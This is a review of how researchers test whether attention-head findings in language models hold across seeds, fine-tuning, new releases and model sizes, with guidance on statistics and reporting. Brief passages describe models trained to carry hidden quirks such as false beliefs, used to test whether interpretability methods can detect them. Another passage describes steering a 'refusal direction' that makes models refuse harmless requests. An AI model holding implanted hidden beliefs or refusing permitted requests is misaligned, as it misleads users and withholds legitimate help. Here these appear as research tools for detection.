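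### Which test suits which claim?

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between asking whether a model encodes a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and which algorithm connects the input to the output. Claims that a finding persists need to be at least as specific, because each calls for a different test:

| Claim | Suitable test |
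|---|---|
| The head still attends in the same way | Compare its maps or head scores |
| The model still depends on the head | Remove or patch the head's output in both models, and do the same with random heads |
| The model depends on where the head attends | Block or replace only the attention weights |
| The head still has the same role | Patch between prompts that differ in one respect, in both models |
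| The same heads still do the task | Keep only those heads in the fine-tuned model, then search that model again for others |
| The heads are still connected in the same way | Compare path patching or edge scores in both models |
| The improvement passes through the head | Patch the head's output between the models, in both directions |

Attribution scores are useful for searching through many candidates, but researchers should confirm the most important edges by patching them directly. Testing only the old heads isn't enough to show that a circuit stayed the same. The original 72 heads kept 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy, yet the new search found a circuit more than twice as large.

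A failed cross-model patch is hard to interpret. The head may have a new function, or it may pass on the same information in a form that the other model can't use. The second explanation is likely for models trained from different seeds, because their token vectors don't share a coordinate system. For such pairs, running the same patching test within each model and comparing the results is better.

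If BERT's head 8-10 still matched direct objects to their verbs in 86.8% of cases after fine-tuning, that would support only the first claim in the table. To support the second, researchers would have to remove the head's output both before and after fine-tuning, and test the model each time on a task where confusing the object with another noun leads to a wrong answer.

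## How much depends on which checkpoint was analysed?

Head 8-10 could pass all of these tests and still be specific to one training run, because the tests compare a pretrained model with its own fine-tuned copies, which start with the same heads. To find out how much a finding depends on the checkpoint, researchers change one aspect of training, such as the seed or the length, and repeat the analysis.

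### Pretraining with another seed

Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT-base 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training data. They used each model in a system that decides which person a pronoun refers to, and measured whether its choices followed the gender statistics of 60 occupations. Accuracy averaged 62.6% and hardly varied across models, but the measure of bias, a correlation between the system's choices and those statistics, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported almost no bias or a strong bias. Some of the spread came from training the pronoun system, but much of it came from pretraining.

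Google's original BERT may not be typical of the models its training procedure produces, either. On most language tests, its score fell within the range of the 25 new models, but it scored higher than all of them at detecting duplicate questions and lower than all of them at finding answers in a passage. These differences may not be due to chance alone, because the new training runs differed from the original in some details.

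These results concern behaviour, but Bali and colleagues compared attention maps directly, using 26 variants of a small GPT-style model. They trained each 2-, 4- and 8-layer variant 50 times and each 12-layer variant five times. To measure a head's stability, they found its best match in the same layer of every other run and averaged the cosine similarities. In one 8-layer model, stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.8. BERT's head 8-10, at a relative depth of 0.67, would be in that range, although BERT is a different kind of model.

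Part of the dip in the middle layers may come from the measure. Heads in the early and late layers were more like the other heads in their layer, so they had more chances of a close match in another run, while a distinctive head needs one particular counterpart. Stability also fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so a figure such as 0.70 means little without the prompt length.

Findings about whole layers may be easier to reproduce than findings about single heads. Bali and colleagues found that the token vectors passed between layers were more stable than the heads, although they measured the two with different indices. Kobayashi and colleagues report that their layer-by-layer results for BERT-base were similar in three models trained from other seeds. In the PolyPythias collection, van der Wal and colleagues found that performance and the linguistic information in the vectors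 developed similarly across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs.

### Word-sense heads in nine training runs

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model work out which sense a word has. "Lamb" is an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb" and meat in "She liked the marinated lamb". They measured the attention from "lamb" to the adjective at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M. To measure how well the model separated the senses, they calculated how much of the variation in human relatedness ratings was explained by the distances between the model's vectors. They repeated both measurements on nine runs with different seeds.

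| Property | Result over the nine seeds |
|---|---|
| When the separation of senses improved sharply | At similar steps in every run |
| When attention to the adjective changed most | Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Layer of the strongest head | Layer 3 in about half the runs, layer 4 in the others |
| How well the final model separated the senses | Varied between runs |

Trott's previous-token heads showed the same split between layers 3 and 4. The splits may match because the adjective always came directly before the noun, so a previous-token head would attend to it. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main training run by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3-1 still attended to the adjective, but head 3-2, which had scored highest on the original sentences, now attended mainly to "of".

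Head 3-2 wasn't purely a previous-token head, since it attended more to these adjectives than to preceding words in general. But for the nine seeds, Rivière and Trott report results only for the original sentences. The replication is good evidence that some head reliably learns to attend to an adjective just before its noun, and much weaker evidence that every run develops a head that would attend to the adjective in another position.

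The cause of the split between layers is also uncertain. Rivière and Trott describe the runs as trained on the same sequence of tokens, which would make the initial weights the cause. But van der Wal and colleagues say the seed also changed the training sequences, so either the weights or the sequences could be responsible.

### Analysing another training step

Which head matters can change during a single training run. At each saved step, Rivière and Trott set a head's query and key matrices to zero so that its attention no longer depended on the text. Disabling head 3-1 harmed the separation of senses earlier in training, while disabling head 3-2 harmed it later. They call this "passing the baton". Two researchers could therefore name different heads and both be right, if one studied an early checkpoint and the other studied the final one.

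*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* describes the same kind of turnover in larger circuits. The study followed the circuits for simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion training tokens. Components with a given function appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Later in training, other heads sometimes took over a function, but the circuit's algorithm stayed the same. The number of components in the circuit fluctuated considerably and tended to be higher in larger models. The steps in the computation were therefore more stable than the set of heads that performed them, at least for tasks simple enough for small models to learn.

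How much training a model needs before its checkpoints are worth studying also varies with size. At step 2,000, after 1.4% of its training, Pythia-14M separated word senses nearly as well as it did at the end. The larger Pythia models kept improving well beyond that step. A training step late enough to represent the finished small model may therefore be too early to represent a larger one.

### Fine-tuning with another seed

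The best-known demonstration that the fine-tuning seed matters is McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, which fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs in which the second sentence swapped the first one's subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A copy that scored 0% would conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor.

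The study is further evidence that models with equal scores can work differently, though it did not examine attention maps. Zhao and Bethard fine-tuned ten times per task, which addresses variation between fine-tuning runs but not variation from the pretraining seed.

Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining all 25 of their models in the same way, on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she", then compared each model with its earlier version. Average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and most of the models improved. The effect was fairly consistent even though the models started with very different levels of bias.

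The same design would work for attention heads. A researcher could fine-tune several pretrained models on one task and subtract each model's original head score from its new one. If the differences were similar, the effect of fine-tuning would generalise across those seeds, even if the heads were in different layers and started with different scores.

### A new release of the same model

A developer may create a release with a name similar to an earlier model's by training the old weights further, in which case each head keeps its number, as in fine-tuning. If the developer instead starts again from random weights, heads with the same number in the two releases no longer correspond.

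In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied updates of the first kind, from InternLM2-7B to InternLM2.5-7B and from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each version with adapters on the same mathematics problems and plotted the activity inside one layer. The outputs of the attention heads looked similar in the old and new versions, but activity in the feed-forward networks differed. They conclude that the update changed the knowledge stored in those networks much more than the way the models relate tokens.

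The evidence for this is limited. The similarity was judged from plots of selected dimensions in layer 18, without a similarity score. Other layers reportedly showed the same regularities. Training both versions on the same problems may also have made them more alike. Most importantly, the plots show activations, which can stay similar even when the attention maps change.

They also took adapters trained on the old version and attached them to the new one without further training. The table gives the results for InternLM on school-level mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval):

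| Adapters trained on | Model tested | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | Old version | 74.4% | 47.6% |
| Old version | New version | 39.5% | 59.8% |
| New version | New version | 79.6% | 63.4% |

The transferred adapters lost almost half of their accuracy in mathematics but did better than before in programming. Whether a result holds after an update can therefore depend on the task. When the researchers randomly switched off parts of the feed-forward networks while training the adapters, the adapters scored 77.6% in mathematics after transfer to the new version. This fits their view that attention changed little, although switching parts off at random might make adapters more robust for other reasons.

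They acknowledge that the method doesn't extend to models pretrained from scratch, and give the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as an example. Anyone repeating a head-level analysis on a new release should first check whether it was trained from the old weights.

### Another training recipe

Models that behave alike can also differ in how easily researchers can interpret them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Researchers use such deliberately altered models, called "model organisms", to test whether an interpretability method can find a known quirk.

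The researchers created each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Four interpretability methods still revealed the quirk much more clearly in some models than in others, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. One of the four was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity. On average, it identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases when a model had been trained directly, but in only 16.3% when a model had acquired the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

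The results also depended on the training data and the starting model. The submarine quirk was generally harder to find when the models learned it from synthetic text. Replacing OLMo2-1B with a Gemma 3 model of similar size changed the ranking of the training methods substantially for cakes but only slightly for Italian food.

The order of the training data, in contrast, made little difference. Szablewski and colleagues trained the cake models on data in three different orders and got nearly the same scores each time. But the methods were generally poor at finding the cake quirk under any order, and scores that low have little room to vary. The experiment also changed only the data order in the last stage of training, so it doesn't contradict the large differences between pretraining seeds.

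None of the four methods uses attention maps, so this study is only indirect evidence that attention findings depend on the training recipe in the same way. Bali and colleagues have more direct evidence. They trained matching sets of models with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW. Both turn gradients into changes to the weights, but AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made the heads of the 8- and 12-layer models clearly more similar across seeds, while the models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser. The size of the seed effect therefore depends on the recipe, and an estimate from one optimiser may not apply to models trained with another.

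### Small models chosen because they are easy to study

Researchers rarely choose a model at random. Rivière and Trott began with Pythia-14M because it was the smallest in its family, which made it convenient for developing their method. They added Pythia-410M because it separated word senses almost as well as the 12-billion-parameter model but took much less compute to analyse. These are sensible reasons, but they don't make either model representative.

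In Pythia-14M, no head attended to the deciding word both when it was further away and when it was a verb or noun instead of an adjective, but several heads in Pythia-410M did. Disabling the selected heads also reduced the separation of senses about 30 times as much in the small model as in the large one. Rivière and Trott suggest that the large model has heads with overlapping functions, which is plausible because it has 384 heads and the small model has 24. Researchers who study only a small model can therefore overestimate how much depends on a single head and miss the more general heads that a larger model develops.

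A stronger selection effect arises when researchers look at several models and write about the one with the clearest pattern. Suppose a pattern occurs in only 20% of seeds. A researcher who examines five seeds has a 67% chance of finding at least one that shows it ($1-0.8^5$). If the paper describes only that model, readers can't tell that the pattern is usually absent. To interpret the result, they also need to know how many models were examined.

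### Why the best head looks better than it is

The same problem occurs within a model, because researchers usually report the highest-scoring head. Each score is based on a limited number of sentences, so some heads score too high by chance, and these are more likely to be reported.

Suppose that all the heads in a model are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and that the measured scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the best head is then

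$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + m_n\,\sigma$$

where $m_n$ depends only on the number of heads. It is about 1.9 for the 24 heads of Pythia-14M, 2.6 for the 144 heads of BERT-base and 3.0 for the 384 heads of BERT-large. If the true score is 30 and the error is 4, the best head will score about 40 in BERT-base and 42 in BERT-large, although every head in both models is equally good.

The remedy is the same as for matching heads between models: choose the head on one set of sentences and report its score on another. If the heads' true scores also vary, with standard deviation $\tau$, the chosen head's expected scores are

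$$\text{first set: } \mu+m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{second set: } \mu+m_n\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

For BERT-base, with $\mu=30$ and $\sigma=4$, this gives:

| Real spread between heads ($\tau$) | Score on the sentences used to choose | Score on new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 34.7 |
| 12 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

When the heads really differ a great deal, selection does little harm. When they barely differ, most of the winner's lead is luck.

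An accuracy $p$ measured on $N$ examples has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Htut and colleagues probably had 27 clausal subjects. With that many examples, a head with a true accuracy of 30% has a standard error of 8.8 points, and the best of 384 such heads would be expected to score about 56%. The real inflation would be smaller because heads in one model tend to make related mistakes, but the 48.1% that Htut and colleagues reported for the best head before fine-tuning needs to be confirmed on other sentences.

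Luck can't explain head 8-10's accuracy of 86.8%. Even with only 1,000 direct objects, a head with a true accuracy of 40% would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the best of 144 such heads would gain about 4 points by luck. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for head 3-2 in Pythia-14M, whose attention to the adjective was 3.7 standard deviations above the average head's.

Head 3-2 had a high score, but it was the one that failed when Rivière and Trott moved the adjective. A second set of sentences with the same structure would have confirmed the score, because the adjective would still have come just before the noun. Repeating a test on similar sentences guards against a chance result, but detecting that a head follows a simpler rule than its label suggests requires sentences with a different structure.

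### What small models can show about a large one

Developers usually train a large model only once, so researchers may hope to estimate how much its attention patterns depend on the seed by comparing smaller models trained with different seeds. If a pattern is missing from half of the smaller models, the architecture and training data don't guarantee it at that size.

Showing that a pattern is universal is harder. If a share $q$ of all seeds lacked it, $k$ runs would all have it with probability $(1-q)^k$. For nine runs, this probability is still 5% when $q$ is 28%, so finding the pattern in all nine doesn't rule out that more than a quarter of seeds lack it. The corresponding share is 11% with 25 runs and 45% with five.

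These limits apply only to models of the same size, trained on the same data with the same recipe. To extend them to a larger model, we have to assume that the seed matters no more there, and Bali and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that. Their deeper models had less stable middle layers, although the 12-layer models were also trained on different data. Heads in an 80-layer model might vary more than those in any model they tested, or larger models might behave differently altogether.

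According to Sellam and colleagues, researchers can report where the result of a model trained only once falls within the range of results from models trained several times, but they can't claim anything about how much the single model would have varied. They also advise accounting for the choice of both test examples and seeds. When they compared two ways of reducing gender bias, the p-value was 0.005 if they allowed only for the seeds, 0.053 if they allowed only for the occupations tested, and 0.132 if they allowed for both.

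Results from small models can still help researchers decide which properties to look for in larger ones. In the Pythia runs, when attention to the adjective emerged was much more regular than which layer it emerged in. Researchers can therefore reasonably predict the timing for a larger Pythia model and test that prediction on its saved checkpoints. They can also test directly whether a head in the large model matters and whether its score holds on new sentences. They would need another pretraining run to learn whether the same training would produce that head again.

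## How are these checks reported, and what should a report contain?

To judge an analysis repeated on a second checkpoint, readers need to know which models, heads and texts it used. Papers differ widely in how much of this they state. The cases below, from 2025 and 2026, illustrate reporting habits but are not a survey, so they don't show how common each habit is.

### How papers word their claims

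*Weight Patching* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.2-3B in its main text and for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B in an appendix. In each model, it finds the heads that matter most for following instructions and measures how much they attend to the instruction. The same heads in the pretrained model and random heads in the tuned model both attend to the instruction much less. The paper concludes that the heads' roles "generalize robustly across the Llama model family". The two comparisons are useful, but three models are weak evidence for a claim about a whole family. The paper also selects the heads anew in each model, so its evidence is about whether some heads play this role in every model, not whether heads at the same positions do.

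*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* shows two of its four models in the main chart of attention changes and the other two in an appendix. It says larger models were left out because of a "shortage of computing resources" and warns that they may behave differently. The warning is honest, but it doesn't replace a test, and it conflicts with the paper's conclusion that smaller models change more. Writing "Llama-3.2-1B changed more than Llama-2-7B" instead would have avoided the conflict.

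Širca and colleagues also cite computing costs as their reason for analysing attention in only two of their six EEG models. They chose the two that performed best, but computing costs don't explain why those two should represent the other four.

Some papers report these checks as heatmaps for readers to compare by eye. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), a study of heads that serve different functions in reasoning, prints heatmaps for five more models in an appendix. It describes a "notable universality" in how few heads serve each function, with closer similarity within each model family. The heatmaps plot heads by number, but head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so readers can compare only the overall density and the layers. A count of the selected heads in each layer would let readers check the description.

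An example map is more informative if readers know how the researchers picked it. Younes used the first sentence of the test set in each language. This rule prevents a researcher from picking the most striking map, although the first sentence may still be unusual. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) studies vectors that make a model perform a task when researchers insert them. It shows the attention of selected heads on one film-review prompt, but also averages their attention over the whole test set and repeats the analysis in seven other models. The selected heads gave more weight to the final tokens than random heads did, as in the example.

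The words "all" and "most" can hide important exceptions. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that the most damaging kind of noise also changed attention most "for all tasks and all models", just after naming an exception, Llama 2 on question answering. It tested three models on three tasks, so "in eight of nine combinations" would have been exact. *Automatic or Controlled?* reports that "most models" attended to a word's earlier occurrences more than chance would predict. A reader wouldn't guess from this that the exceptions include the largest instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which were below chance.

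### A result that changed with more models

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested whether the heads that most resemble human brain activity also matter most for a task. People and models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The researchers began with Llama-3.1-70B, then repeated the main analyses in 16 more models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

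The additional models changed two results. In the first model, Llama-3.1-70B, removing the most brain-like heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. Across all 17 models, it did more harm than random removal in 15. Llama-3.1-70B also had a correlation of 0.23 between a head's resemblance to brain activity and how well it represented the abstract pattern. Over all 17 models, that correlation averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.20 to 0.33, and it was negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model. Pinier and colleagues give counts and ranges, so readers can see where the result fails.

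They also state how far each claim extends. They call one difference between two groups of heads "a property of the cohort, not of one model", and say that a later set of analyses used only Llama-3.1-70B and Pythia-1.4B.

In all 17 models, they found that the 20 most brain-like heads included a cluster that attended mainly to the element occurring only once. But 46.7% of all heads fitted that profile, so almost any 20 heads would include several. They also report this percentage, and without it a reader could easily overrate the finding.

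### Why the model is often the unit of evidence

Suppose that a head scores 85% on 10,000 sentences. The number of sentences makes the score precise for that model, but it provides no information about how much another model would differ. If true scores vary between models with standard deviation $\tau$, and results for single sentences vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $M$ models tested on $N$ separate sentences each has a standard error of

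$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2}{MN}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is $\tau=10$ points between models and $\sigma=40$ points between sentences. Testing two models on 1,000 sentences each then gives a standard error of 7.1 points, and raising that to 10,000 sentences each leaves it at 7.1. Testing eight models on 250 sentences each lowers it to 3.6 with the same total of 2,000 sentences. Extra heads from the same model don't substitute for extra models, because they all come from one training run. If the claim is about a single named model, sentences are the right unit.

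Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, faced the same problem with pairs of models, though they studied directions in a model's token vectors rather than attention maps. For example, they calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average vector for harmless instructions from its average for harmful ones. Adding this direction to the model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests.

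They tested whether a direction found in one model works in another. For each pair, they fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's vectors from the first model's vectors on the same unlabelled prompts. They used the map to carry the direction across and measured

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the refusal rate on harmless prompts without any intervention, and the other two terms are the rates with the carried direction and with the second model's own direction. A value of 100% means that the carried direction works as well as the native one. The study covered 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and therefore 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs. The main experiments used five seeds, which changed the prompts but not the models, and random directions served as controls.

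Those 110 pairs are not 110 independent tests. Each model belongs to 20 of them, ten times as the source and ten times as the target, so one unusual model affects all 20. Armstrong and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals with a bootstrap that resamples models:

1. Draw 11 models at random from the 11, allowing repeats.
2. Weight each pair by how often both of its models came up. If one came up twice and the other three times, the pair counts six times.
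3. Calculate the weighted average of $R$.
4. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

These intervals were two to three times wider than intervals that treat the pairs as independent. For example, when the researchers fitted the map on ordinary questions, average recovery was 54%, with an interval from 37% to 70%. Treating the pairs as independent would have made the interval roughly 11 to 17 points wide instead of 33. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, these 100 pairs gave about as much information as 11 to 25 independent pairs.

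Even the wider intervals may be too narrow for a claim about language models in general. The 11 models include three Llamas, three Qwens and three Gemmas, and models from one family often share training data and design. Resampling whole families would account for this, but five families are too few for a reliable interval.

### Agreement between seeds

For comparisons between training runs, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, propose a measure of cross-seed agreement:

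$$\bar s=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j\neq i}s(H_i,H_j)}{K(K-1)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of seeds, $H_i$ is the set of features or mechanisms found with seed $i$, and $s$ is any measure of similarity between two sets. For attention heads, $s$ could be the average best-match similarity. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it includes both directions when a measure depends on which model you start from, as best match does.

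Suppose that three training runs give agreement scores of 0.90 and 0.84 between runs 1 and 2, 0.70 and 0.66 between runs 1 and 3, and 0.72 and 0.68 between runs 2 and 3. The mean agreement $\bar s$ is 0.75, which hides that runs 1 and 2 agree well (0.87 on average) and run 3 agrees less with both (0.69 on average). With few seeds, a report should print all the values. Researchers can't treat these six values as independent observations, because they come from only three training runs.

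The report also has to state what the seed changed. The definition by Barez and colleagues covers repeated training or application of the interpretability method, which makes sense for a method with random elements. Computing an attention map involves no random choice, so repeating it on the same checkpoint would give an agreement of about 1 without showing whether the finding holds in another training run. The useful seeds for attention findings are those used in pretraining and fine-tuning.

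Reusing a seed doesn't always reproduce a result exactly. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests ways of detecting when an intervention produces the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Running the same code for one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor changed several detection scores by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the method includes an optimisation step. Fine-tuning is also an optimisation, so a report should name the hardware used for it. Attention maps from a fixed checkpoint should vary much less between processors.

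### What a report should contain

Missing details can make even careful studies impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly correct but that their methods made them incomparable. Lan and colleagues point to biology, where a standard called MIAME specifies the minimum information that researchers must report about certain gene-expression experiments. For a check on an attention finding, the minimum could be:

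| Item | What to state | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Full name, revision, training step, tuning stage and number format | None |
| Correspondence | The rule for pairing heads, and whether several heads can share a partner | None |
| Measure | Formula, unit, order of averaging and treatment of sinks | None |
| Input text | Source, length, number of sentences and any chat template | None |
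| Yardstick | Reference divergence, control task or random heads | Low for random heads, more for a control task |
| Seeds | Number of pretraining seeds and of fine-tuning seeds, separately | High for pretraining |
| Choice of heads | Method, number of candidates and sentences used | None |
| Results | Every model tried, including failures | None |
| Claim | What persisted: a role, a position, a particular head or its causal importance | None |

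The revision identifies one version of a model's files, since a developer can replace the files without changing the model's name. The number format matters because researchers often compress large models to fit them into memory. Armstrong and colleagues list the name and format of all 11 models, and mark the two largest as running in 4-bit precision, but they don't list the revisions.

A report should list every model tried, including any that were later excluded. Armstrong and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B as a target for the refusal direction because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with. In another test, they excluded Gemma-2-27B by a criterion they had added after the main run. They disclose this and report average recovery both without that model (82%) and with it (75%).

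Arbitrary settings, such as the threshold for counting a sink, should have their own check. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity to a setting by dividing the range of the results by their mean. If 60%, 50% and 40% of heads count as having a sink at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the sensitivity is (60 − 40)/50, or 0.40.

A paper can include every item in the table and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to help readers find gaps rather than to certify results. Readers still have to use the reported items to judge, for instance, whether a control task was too easy.

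### A vague claim and a full report

The following sentence is invented, but papers often make claims of this form:

> Heads that track direct objects are robust across model sizes and persist after fine-tuning.

A full report of the same invented study might read:

> We tested two sizes of the Alder model: small (12 layers of 12 heads, five pretraining seeds) and large (24 layers of 16 heads, one seed). All are final pretraining checkpoints in 16-bit format, and the appendix lists their revisions. We scored every head by how often a direct object's largest attention weight fell on its verb, ignoring the start and separator tokens. In each pretrained model, we chose the best head on 500 news sentences and scored it on 1,000 others. The best fixed-distance rule scored 40%. We fine-tuned each model three times on question answering and three times on a control task with arbitrary labels, for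 the same number of steps. We matched heads by role between models, and by number before and after fine-tuning. The table covers every model we tested and gives averages over the three runs. No standard deviation exceeded 2 points.

| Pretrained model | Head | Before | After control task | After question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, seed 1 | 8-3 | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Small, seed 2 | 7-11 | 81% | 80% | 80% |
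| Small, seed 3 | 8-6 | 86% | 84% | 83% |
| Small, seed 4 | 8-1 | 79% | 79% | 77% |
| Small, seed 5 | 5-9 | 44% | 43% | 42% |
| Large, seed 1 | 15-4 | 85% | 82% | 61% |

> Four of the five small models and the large model had a head with this role. In the fifth small model, the best head barely beat the fixed-distance rule. Tuning on question answering lowered the score by 1 to 3 points in the four small models, compared with 0 to 2 points for the control task. In the large model it lowered the score by 24 points, compared with 3 for the control task. When we searched the tuned large model again, head 14-2 scored 78% on the second set of sentences, so the model still had a head with this role, but the head we originally chose had largely lost it. With only one large model, we cannot tell whether its size or its particular training run explains the difference. We did not remove any heads,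 so we do not claim that the models depend on them.

An abstract has no room for all these details, but it can still state the finding exactly in only slightly more words than a vague summary would take. For example, it could read, "A direct-object head occurred in four of five small models and in the one large model, where fine-tuning on question answering weakened it."

### What the checks cost

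Few developers release several pretraining seeds, and large models are expensive to run, so a strict standard could discourage work on the models that people use. Barez and colleagues concede that their full evaluation might be too expensive for large studies.

Most items in the table, however, only require researchers to write down decisions they have already made. Splitting the sentences into one set for choosing heads and another for scoring them also takes no extra computing. Including these items would have clarified most of the vague claims quoted earlier.

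Studying seeds also takes little computing when someone else has already trained the models. Trott analysed his 36 Pythia runs on a 2022 Mac laptop. For large models, researchers can sometimes use an approximation that needs less computing, after testing it once. Pinier and colleagues compared full activation patching with attribution patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads, so the team used attribution patching, the faster method, for the other 16 models. This saved a great deal of computing, although they had checked the agreement in only one model.

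Most researchers still cannot pretrain a large model a second time, but they can note in the same table row as the score that the result comes from one seed, as Armstrong and colleagues do for experiments they ran only once. If they have computing time left, they will usually learn more about whether a finding generalises by testing another model than by running several thousand more sentences through the first one.
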